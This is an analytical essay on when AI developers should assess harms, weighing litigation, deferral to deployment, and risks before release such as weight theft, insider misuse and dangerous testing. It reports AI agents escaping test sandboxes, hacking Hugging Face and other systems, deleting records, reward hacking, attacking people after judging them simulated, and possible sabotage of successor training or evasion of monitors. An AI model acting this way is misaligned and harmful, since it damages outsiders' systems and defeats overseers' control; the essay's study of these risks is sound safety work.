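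The rest will be harder. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say that they had to divert resources from other work, and the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so they may well meet this requirement. They must then show that the practices are unlawful or unfair. Hacking is illegal, but the relevant crimes usually require intent, and it isn't obvious whose intent counts when an agent acts by itself. No statute bans developing superintelligence. California's own frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which suggests that legislators expected them to keep building frontier models.

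The public nuisance claim could fill this gap, but a judge who stops a nuisance before it happens will want strong evidence that the harm is coming. Amodei's 25% is an estimate about the future of AI in general, so a judge can't infer from it how likely Anthropic's next model is to hurt anyone. The requested order is also so broad that the judge would have to define a "new model", supervise several of the world's largest companies, and consider the benefits that people would lose. Many judges would leave such a decision to Congress. A narrower order, such as one requiring companies to seal off their test agents properly, would be much easier to justify and enforce.

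As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response.

Florida is trying something similar against OpenAI alone. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state's attorney general asked a state court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors off ChatGPT. The state's lawyers argued that OpenAI had itself supported such limits and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The request was still pending in mid-November, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida filed it, and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards. A company that pauses can face legal trouble too, since another lawsuit accuses several AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

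### The eight harms in court

The table gives the prospects of a damages claim against Larch's developer under American law. These estimates are rough because state laws differ and courts have decided few cases about AI.

| | Harm | Could a victim win damages from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test agent damages a stranger's computers | Probably, since no outsider intervened and similar accidents have happened |
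| 2 | Someone steals the weights | Possibly, if security was careless and the victim can trace the harm to the stolen copy |
| 3 | A user gets serious help towards a biological weapon | Possibly, if the developer left out a reasonable safeguard, but it may be unable to pay |
| 4 | A user commits fraud | Unlikely, because the loss is purely financial |
| 5 | Long chats harm a vulnerable user | Possibly, after *Garcia* |
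| 6 | The bank makes biased loan decisions | Unlikely, since the main claim is against the bank |
| 7 | An occupation loses jobs | No |
| 8 | Training causes emissions | Very unlikely, because nobody could trace an injury to one company's emissions |

Job losses and emissions are among the easiest harms on the list to foresee, so they are excluded for some other reason. Courts have never made a company compensate workers merely because its invention replaced them. If they had, the makers of tractors and spreadsheets would have owed money to millions of people.

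## What is the case for leaving harms to be assessed at deployment?

Courts have an advantage over everyone else who assesses Larch. By the time a case reaches them, they can find out who used the model, what for, and what happened. Many researchers think other assessors need some of this information too, so most harms should wait until someone deploys the model. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether a model's output harms anyone depends on who uses it and for what.
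2. The developer doesn't know this at training time.
3. The deployer does know.
4. So the deployer should assess the harm.

The bank's use of Larch for loan applications fits this argument well. During training, Larch's developer can check whether the model associates certain names with unpaid debts. But whether anyone is refused a loan because of that association depends on whether the bank shows Larch the applicants' names, how much weight it gives the model's answer, and whether staff review refusals. The bank knows these things, but the developer would have to guess, and a bad guess may also lead it to block harmless uses.

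### Can a model be safe by itself?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for the first two steps in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and the details are attached. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. Guaranteeing that a model never writes a phishing email would require it to refuse to write emails at all.

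They make a similar point about disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. To help others prepare, testers who attack a model before release should find out what criminals will soon be able to do with it, rather than whether anyone could misuse it, since someone always could.

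The essay is less absolute than its title. It accepts that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It is mainly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to problems like bias and accidents. It also says that studying the model makes sense for bad legal or medical advice. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them.

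The essay's biology example has held up least well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about making pathogens was already online, that the laboratory work was the hard part, and that the only way to ensure a model didn't help was to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card showed that the company now thinks a model could help with known weapons. But it filters only certain high-risk work and makes exceptions for vetted users, and the vetting supplies part of the context that the essay says a model lacks.

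The phishing example is also weaker for agents. A request to write one email contains very little information about the sender's plans, but an agent that builds a fake login page, sends the emails and collects the passwords carries out the whole fraud.

### Is there time to wait?

Deferring assessment is safer if harms develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect this of many harms. They think AI will keep improving quickly, but its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They favour many kinds of defence, with society's resilience at the centre.

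If they are right, no occupation will disappear the week Larch comes out, and economists will have time to measure what is happening. But slow adoption by hospitals and employers doesn't protect against criminals, who can try a new tool without a committee's approval. Kapoor and colleagues don't oppose early testing, and they plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly as an early warning.

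### Three layers of evaluation

A developer's own tests can mislead even when a model has only one purpose. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

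*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, divides evaluation into three layers, each covering more of a model's surroundings. The paper uses misinformation as an example. At the *capability* layer, an evaluator measures how often a model makes false statements. At the *human interaction* layer, the evaluator tests whether people believe them, which may depend on who the users are and whether the product labels AI-generated content. At the *systemic impact* layer, the evaluator looks for effects on society, such as a loss of trust in the news. Those effects depend partly on whether it has good fact-checkers.

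| Layer | What evaluators can do before release | What they can do after release | Who is usually best placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Inspect training data, test early versions, attack the finished model | Retest after updates | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | Run experiments with volunteers, try out a planned product | Monitor real use, follow users over months | The company that builds the product |
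| Systemic impact | Forecast, simulate, study similar technologies, run pilots | Measure effects on jobs, institutions and the environment | Governments and other outsiders |

Some harms can't be assessed until a model is deployed. An experiment lasting an afternoon can't show whether a chatbot makes people lonelier over a year. Other harms are too small to detect in any one conversation but become clear across a population.

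Weidinger and colleagues stress, though, that evaluators can do some work on every layer at any point in development. For a general-purpose model, they suggest imagining likely applications, starting with the riskiest, and following the steps a user would take. Larch's developer could build a mock loan application before release and test it on thousands of invented applicants. The bank would still need to test its own system, but the mock-up might reveal a problem while the developer could still retrain the model.

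A developer often knows more about its future users than the second step of the argument assumes. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind prepared to test its Gemini models. The company's experience with earlier releases suggested that people would ask about medicine, employment and current affairs, so it paid particular attention to answers on those subjects. A company releasing its first model has no such experience, but the leading developers now have years of it.

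### The same answer for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a user's circumstances change the safety of advice. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money and used them to produce six questions on each of eight themes, such as managing debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, which contained no personal details.

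The researchers also recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again for each client.

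The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, and the same answers scored 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability. For clients with medium vulnerability, the health answers fell to about 4, while the financial answers stayed close to their score for a generic user. For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for all three models and both subjects.

Real users might mention their problems and get better answers. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. One version started with the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and the other with those that regular users of language models said they would be most likely to disclose. The two versions gave similar results because the lists largely overlapped. With the added facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to nearly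 4, still about a point below the score that o3 gave without seeing the client's profile.

These numbers support the first step of the argument, but they are rough. No human experts checked o3's ratings, and a model given details of someone's poverty and illness may rate almost any advice lower. Kempermann and colleagues trust the direction of the results more than the exact scores.

The study gives much less support to the rest of the argument. If someone asks ChatGPT about their debts, the deployer is OpenAI, which also developed the model and may know nothing about the user beyond what they have typed. The researchers also found the gap without deploying anything. Before selling any subscriptions, Larch's developer could run the same kind of test with invented clients and with human experts checking the ratings.

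### Fairness without a fixed target

Bias is probably the best example of a harm that depends on context. A law about hiring or lending can set a fixed target, such as requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of every other group's. A bank that approved 60% of men's applications would then have to approve at least 48% of women's. Larch has no approval rate to compare with such a target until someone uses it to decide applications.

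Removing bias from the model in advance can also backfire. Old property deeds in the United States sometimes contain clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a house. If a developer trained Larch never to produce racist language, it might be useless to someone searching for those clauses. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* to argue that nobody can say what a fair outcome is for a model with no set use.

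The researchers, from Stanford and Cornell Tech, would instead require companies to gather and share information. Suppliers of general-purpose models would study how training decisions affect bias later on, and disclose which companies use their models and in what fields. A supplier that couldn't afford the research would have to disclose enough for outsiders to do it. Deployers would report what they use the model for, how they personalise its answers and, with privacy protections, which social groups their users belong to. They would also test for bias before and after launch.

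Knowing who uses a model matters because one flaw can affect several decisions about the same person. Suppose a woman applies for a job, a flat and a college course, and all three organisations screen applications with Larch. If the model undervalues something in her history, all three may reject her. Each organisation sees only its own decision, and she has no way of knowing that the rejections have a common cause.

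This modest form of deferral leaves the judgement about fairness until someone knows how the model will be used, but it gives the developer work from the start. Its main weakness is that a company can publish an unflattering result and carry on as before. Raman and colleagues accept that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, but they point to cases where bad publicity led companies to change their systems.

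The proposal doesn't include disclosure of training data, partly because no reliable method exists for predicting from such data how a later product will treat people. If researchers develop such methods, more of the assessment could move back to training time.

### What deployers can't see or fix

A deployer may know exactly how it will use a model and still be unable to assess it. The bank sends Larch an application and gets an answer, but it can't inspect the weights or the training data. Smaller deployers may have no machine learning experts, and they have little bargaining power. If a credit union asks for detailed bias tests and the developer refuses, it can accept the refusal or look for another supplier, whose terms may be no better.

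In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the lawyer Fabian Teichmann proposes dividing the duties according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who can act. A hospital or bank would then be responsible for staff training and human oversight. But some defects are much easier for the developer to fix. Teichmann gives the example of a model that sometimes repeats personal data from its training set. Larch's bank could block answers that look like phone numbers, but it couldn't remove the numbers from the weights.

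In cases of misuse, the person who knows the context best is often the criminal, who won't carry out an impact assessment. For example, a fraudster knows what an email is for.

Other harms are spread so thinly that no deployer can see them. Suppose a flaw in Larch lowers the approval rate for one group of applicants from 50% to 49%. A bank with 400 applicants from that group would approve 196 of them on average instead of 200. But the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

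√(np(1 − p)) = √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10

A shortfall of 4 is well within normal variation, so even a careful bank would probably miss it. Across 1,000 such banks, there would be 4,000 fewer approvals, and the standard deviation would be only about 316. Anyone with all the banks' records would easily spot the problem, but no bank has the others' records, and neither does the developer unless the banks share their decisions.

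A harm can also build up as one component passes its results to the next. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives an invented example. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis. The company's server then passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The employee was only briefly stressed but now has a formal report on file.

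Different organisations may run each of these components, and every component may have worked as its makers intended. Testing the language model alone would find nothing wrong, and testing the whole chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report but not which component caused it. Neumann and Singh expect the cause to be harder to trace with agents, because an agent can choose its tools as it works, so the chain of components may differ each time.

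They don't measure how often such cascades cause harm, so this is a reason to look for the problem rather than evidence that it is common. It also doesn't justify returning the whole assessment to the developer, who can't see the database or the crisis plan. Someone needs enough access to test the components together, and in many products nobody has that access.

### Information, monitoring and shared duties

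Supporters of deferral would address the problem of access by requiring developers to pass on what they know. The EU AI Act already makes developers of general-purpose models give technical information to companies that build on them. Teichmann compares this information to a standardised model card, which the bank's engineers could use as a starting point for their own risk assessment. It would help the bank a great deal if the developer had tested Larch on lending, but otherwise the developer would have nothing useful to pass on.

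Monitoring after release is a better answer to misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an account is easier to judge than a single request, because it may have made hundreds of requests and investigators can look for signs of a real attack. One polite email about an unpaid invoice is unremarkable, but 400 of them in the names of 400 different companies would suggest fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model for others to monitor and report misuse, including hosts of models with downloadable weights. This requirement would not cover people who run a downloaded copy on their own computers, and some victims will have paid before a host notices the fraud.

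Most of these writers still hold developers responsible when assessment is deferred. Raman and colleagues say that developers should remain accountable for the models they distribute, and Teichmann wants every company in the chain to assess the risks at its own stage. But shared duties can fail as tiering in environmental law can, with each assessor leaving a problem to the other. To prevent this, the companies have to agree in writing who will test what. For example, Larch's developer could report error rates from a mock lending task, the bank could test its system on past applications, and a regulator could combine the results from many banks.

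Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think developers morally ought to bear some of that cost, because developers profit from the model's beneficial uses, but they see no legal way to make them do so.

### Which of the eight harms can wait?

The argument is strongest for harms that depend on how a legitimate organisation uses Larch, but it is weak when there is no deployer yet or the deployer is causing the harm.

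| | Harm | Does the case for waiting hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test agent damages a stranger's computers | No, because it happens before anyone deploys Larch |
| 2 | Someone steals the weights | No, because the thief may strike first, and no deployer guards the developer's copy |
| 3 | A user gets serious help towards a biological weapon | No, because the developer can test for the ability without knowing the user |
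| 4 | A user commits fraud | Half: the intent often shows only in use, but the fraudster won't assess it |
| 5 | Long chats harm a vulnerable user | Half: some effects take months to appear, but the developer can test answers for many kinds of user first |
| 6 | The bank makes biased loan decisions | Yes, if the developer tests for general bias and shares the results |
| 7 | An occupation loses jobs | Yes, though governments can measure it better than any one employer |
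| 8 | Training causes emissions | No, because training is over by then |

Narayanan and Kapoor might dispute the answer for biological weapons, since they would put most of the defences at the points where an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment. Those defences are worth having whatever Larch can do. But laboratory suppliers can't prepare for a more capable model unless someone tells them what it can do, and before release only the developer and any testers it invites can find that out.

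## Which risks cannot wait until deployment?

An assessment timed to the release date comes too late for harms that can happen before the developer has any customers. A thief can copy Larch's weights, an employee can misuse them, and the model can damage real computers during a test. These risks weaken the case for waiting, which depends on a model doing little harm before it is deployed.

### Where the argument came from

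The draft EU AI Act and many similar proposals focused on risky applications. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could do harm even in an application that looked safe. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Like the capability thresholds that companies later adopted, this rule doesn't depend on who the users are.

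They put the first check before training. A developer would test earlier and smaller models to forecast what the planned model could do, then test the new model at regular intervals during the training run. If a result was worrying, the developer could delay or pause the run to change the data or switch to a smaller model. They also advised companies to have other work ready for the idle chips and not to promise customers a release date, since stopping would otherwise be much harder.

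*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper led by Markus Anderljung, gave three reasons for regulating the most advanced models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after deployment, and it is hard to stop those abilities from spreading.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gave the argument its present form in January 2025. Testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, because the main danger is to the customer. METR compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must secure long before anyone has a use for them. It warned that, even before release, models could be stolen, be misused by employees, or pursue goals that nobody gave them. At a minimum, it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

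### Theft of the weights

If a thief runs Larch without its filters, the developer cannot stop them by closing an account. METR adds that withdrawing a model from use ends most kinds of misuse but not the risk of theft, which lasts as long as the developer keeps the weights.

If the chance of theft is q each month, the chance that it happens within n months is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q, the monthly chance of theft, is 1%, and Larch's weights exist for six months before it goes on sale. The chance of theft before release is then about 6%, and a safety test in the final week would not reduce it. The 1% is invented, and nobody has a good figure for the real risk.

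METR gave no example of someone stealing a leading developer's weights, so the case here rests on the mechanism and on what developers fear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by April the company's security team thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic then cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights.

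Before pre-training, Larch's developer could assess what kind of thief the finished model would attract and whether its own security could keep that thief out. If not, the developer could improve its security first or train a less dangerous model, but once the weights exist, it can only protect or delete them.

### Misuse by insiders

Employees often get a model months before the public does, and sometimes without its filters. METR's example is an image generator that can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. The company adds restrictions before release, but until then any employee with access can make convincing fakes, and the public doesn't know such fakes are possible.

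*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company whose internal models speed up its own research could pull far ahead of everyone else, and that a few people could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before outsiders noticed. This is a hypothetical scenario, and the paper gives no case of it happening.

The lapses Anthropic has disclosed, such as the missing biology filters on contractors' conversations, look like carelessness. In August it was also building controls to stop employees from *accidentally* running agents with weaker protections. These lapses still matter because a malicious employee could exploit the same gaps.

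To manage the risk from insiders, the developer needs to assess what Larch can do before giving staff access, though not necessarily before training. The developer can then restrict the unfiltered version to people who need it and log what they do.

### Harm during testing

Testing is the route with the most evidence. The table draws on accounts by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI, AISI and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

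| Incident | Stage | Who was affected | What the company or tester knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, from January 2026 | Routine hacking tests before release, built by an outside partner | Several organisations, including one where a model deleted records | Audits had found milder forms of the behaviour but gave no warning of anything this severe |
| OpenAI's models, July 2026 | Internal hacking tests | Hugging Face, users of two other services, and OpenAI itself | Staff had seen warning signs since May but hadn't understood them |
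| Mainly Anthropic's Mythos 5, 25 to 28 July 2026 | AISI's hacking tests, with some filters off | Open-source maintainers and others, with no resulting harm found | AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for weaker models and was slow to reconsider |
| An OpenAI model, 20 September 2026 | A test of information searching, on a model still in training | A public chatbot, which received unauthorised queries | OpenAI had announced stronger controls on 18 August |

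The July incident at OpenAI is the best evidence about when to assess risks. The hazard was the safety assessment itself, which OpenAI was running to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need at release. As with Anthropic's Model 2, a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

The warning signs began during training in May and June, when agents in several runs reached the internet and exchanged messages, neither of which OpenAI had permitted. One team noticed some of this in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. Security staff repaired the affected system in early July and the tests resumed, but the security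 leaders didn't know what the first team had seen in May. Within days, the agents were inside Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents during testing. Kahn reports that some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in others the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

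AISI's incident is weaker evidence that harm comes before release. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released with its filters on, and by the end of August Anthropic had partners using Mythos 5 without safeguards against hacking. The incident does show that a test can be dangerous whether or not the model has been released. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

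### What an earlier assessment could have changed

The simplest remedy is to isolate the test environment better. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic thinks its own incidents wouldn't have happened if its partner's tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. Larch's developer could check that its test environment is isolated without measuring any capability.

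Developers can also intervene during training. If a reinforcement learning task has a loophole, the model can earn the reward by cheating, and training then makes cheating more likely. OpenAI found that this had happened in a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

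Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model in 80 of its own training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

Anthropic had already been looking for such flaws. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating, and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. A developer can only take these steps during training, because by release the learned behavior is already in the model's weights.

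Mythos 5 still misbehaved, and Anthropic looked for but couldn't find a root cause of its biased reasoning about whether its targets were real. Such reasoning appeared in some training transcripts but didn't become more common during training. Checking the training environments is clearly worthwhile, but it doesn't explain everything that went wrong.

### Using a model to build the next one

A developer may also use Larch to write code, generate training data and run tests for its successor. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned or compromised model could sabotage this work, in ways similar to those considered in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. The harm to people outside the company would come only after the successor was in use, and an assessment of the successor at release might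 miss a flaw that Larch had hidden.

This kind of use starts early and can overlap with training. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, and OpenAI's researchers used their coding agent, Codex, to debug the training of new Codex versions.

So far, the evidence on whether models actually commit sabotage is reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. But the setting was simulated, and one of the models, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, is now fairly old.

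Larch's developer could assess the model before letting it change anything in a successor's training, and record each change as the model makes it, because that record is almost impossible to reconstruct afterwards. If someone later found a fault in Larch, the developer would know which parts of the successor to check.

### Weights that anyone can download

Unlike theft or testing, publishing the weights is a form of external deployment, but assessing it is urgent because the developer can't undo it. If users of an online service find a dangerous ability in Larch, the company can add a filter that afternoon. Once the weights are downloadable, the company can still publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one.

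An assessment after training but before publication can still prevent harm, because the developer can decide not to publish the model. But some fixes have to be made earlier. Anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the filters or cheaply retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, so a developer that plans to publish has to rely more on keeping harmful knowledge out of the model by filtering the data before pre-training. If it discovers the problem after training, it may have to train the model again or keep it private.

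The added harm also depends on what else people can download. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the hacking ability of its July models soon. Once several do, withholding one more would prevent much less harm. Any developer can offer this as an excuse, but it isn't true for the first one to publish a model with a new ability.

### Safeguards that take months

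Some protections take so long to build that the developer has to start before it has a model to test. In early April, Anthropic began a security effort that took priority over other work, including research. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Most teams finished by early summer.

OpenAI tried to move faster. It paused training for two weeks in late July and announced a range of improvements in August. After the escape on 20 September, it again paused training its most advanced models. The practical harm from the escape seems to have been small, though Kahn notes that the research firm Transluce found signs of a possible attack on a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend. OpenAI hadn't replied to questions about it.

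If Larch's developer needs five months to secure its systems and pre-training takes three, the developer has to start two months before pre-training begins to be ready when it ends. That means acting on a forecast, and Anthropic's experience with its scaling buffer suggests that such forecasts are unreliable. Still, some security work is useful however the model turns out. For example, Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

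### How little outsiders can see

Victims may not know they were part of a test. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by its first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found the January incident only in August, after its first search had missed the records. Hugging Face did detect the attack, but disclosed the breach without identifying the source. The public learned several days later that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026).

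Stix and colleagues found very little public information about how companies use their own models. They examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed or proposed, and in most of them the word "deploy" could cover internal use. They also looked at rules for pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where regulators restrict access and require risk assessments before a product reaches the market.

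Newer laws require some reports on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor the EU's Code specifies exactly what to disclose. They suggest that companies report how long their models work without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how many employees have access. A company could answer these questions without revealing much about its methods. Companies would give more sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence, since competitors could copy them and a misaligned model could use them to evade its monitors.

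Written answers still leave outsiders relying on the company's own account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees. So far, most outside testers have only sent questions to a model through an external interface, so they learn little about the company's monitoring or its staff.

The two trials of this approach were small. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable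 AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

### Does deployment just start earlier?

A sceptic could accept every incident above and still defend the old rule of assessing a model before deployment. Testing a model and asking it to write code are both ways of using it. On this view, deployment begins earlier than people thought, and the rule works if the company assesses the model before its first use of any kind. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that none of the summer's three disclosures, by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, involved ordinary commercial use. All three concerned tests with reduced safeguards or unusually permissive conditions.

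This is largely right, and it makes the arguments for early assessment and deferral more compatible than either side tends to admit. Deferral assigns the assessment to whoever knows how the model will be used. In an internal test, that is the developer, which can't claim not to know the context, as it can with the bank's loan application.

A model's weights can be stolen even if nobody uses the model, so the risk of theft exists before deployment. Reinforcement learning can also create risks before deployment, because the model acts on computers while it learns. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission during a training run, so an assessment scheduled for the end of training would have missed it.

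### From an ability to a harm

Another objection is that an ability hurts nobody by itself. A version of Larch that could design a pathogen would be harmless on a disconnected computer in a locked room. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb assumes misuse, but critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor consider that step the most important. A developer who followed the rule strictly could abandon a useful model because of crimes that good security and filters would have prevented.

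The reply is that the rule sets a level of caution, and the developer can still train the model if its protections are strong enough. We likewise lock up a vial of smallpox without having to predict a particular theft. But this reply only works for extreme harms. Shevlane and colleagues left out dangers that depend mainly on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because testing the model reveals less about them. They also left incompetent models to existing kinds of test. A capability test on Larch therefore can't show what will happen to jobs.

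### Can a test find the danger in time?

Measurement is the hardest problem for early assessment. UK AISI considers it significantly harder to test whether a model *will* misbehave than to test what it can do. Anthropic got no warning of the 2026 incidents from its audits of finished models, so tests on partly trained models could easily do worse.

Even a good test can miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. The three incidents it found involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If that rate applied independently to each run, a developer running 1,000 more tests would have only about a 4% chance of seeing the behaviour. The runs weren't really independent, as four of the six involved attacks on the same target. In AISI's tests, the rate for Mythos 5 was nine in 43, or 21%. Small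 differences in the task and its surroundings can evidently change the rate greatly.

A further weakness of simulations is that a model may behave differently if it treats the setting as fake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked people after reasoning, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. It frequently did so even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the setting is simulated.

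These difficulties weaken the case for precise thresholds more than the case for assessing risks early. OpenAI didn't need a sophisticated forecast in May, because its staff had already seen agents accessing the internet without permission. Someone needed to connect that observation with the later alert and stop the tests. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but it made that judgement with hindsight, and a company could not finish a training run if it stopped for every odd event.

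### What this means for the eight harms

The argument applies to fewer harms than its supporters sometimes suggest, but it does apply to the most severe one. The table lists the latest point at which an assessment could still prevent each harm through the routes described here.

| | Harm | Does the argument reach it? | Latest useful point to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test agent damages a stranger's computers | Yes | Before the model first acts on a computer, including in training |
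| 2 | Someone steals the weights | Yes | Before weights worth stealing exist |
| 3 | A user gets serious help towards a biological weapon | Yes | Before staff get access, or before pre-training if theft is a serious risk or the developer plans to publish the weights |
| 4 | A user commits fraud | Only for stolen or published weights | Before publication |
| 5 | Long chats harm a vulnerable user | No | After some real use, with earlier tests as a guide |
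| 6 | The bank makes biased loan decisions | No | Before the bank starts using its application |
| 7 | An occupation loses jobs | No | During wide use |
| 8 | Training causes emissions | Only on timing | Before pre-training |

The argument partly applies to fraud, because a developer can't monitor accounts once it has published the weights, but that doesn't make fraud a capability-level danger like a biological weapon. Emissions can't wait either, though the reason is unrelated to Larch's capabilities. The developer could estimate emissions from the planned number of chips, their power use and the local electricity supply before switching anything on.

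## When does waiting for better information cost more than it saves?

A year after release, anyone assessing Larch can use complaints, bank records and incident reports instead of forecasts. But by then a thief may have copied the weights, and the bank may have turned away people who deserved a loan.

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this dilemma in 1980. Genus and Stirling quote his account in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While people can still control a technology easily, they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once those effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". For example, if a thousand companies have built products on Larch, withdrawing it would break those products.

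Collingridge preferred decisions that people could correct later, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He also wanted to keep several technical options available so that nobody relied on just one. Larch's developer could follow this advice by selling access, which it can withdraw, instead of publishing the weights.

Knowing more about a harm doesn't always mean having less control over it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a paper in the UCLA Law Review, considers knowledge and control separately, and counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage. That describes most of what Larch can do. But before training starts, its developer can estimate the emissions from training and has full control over them, so it doesn't have to choose between knowledge and control for that harm.

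### What an open option is worth

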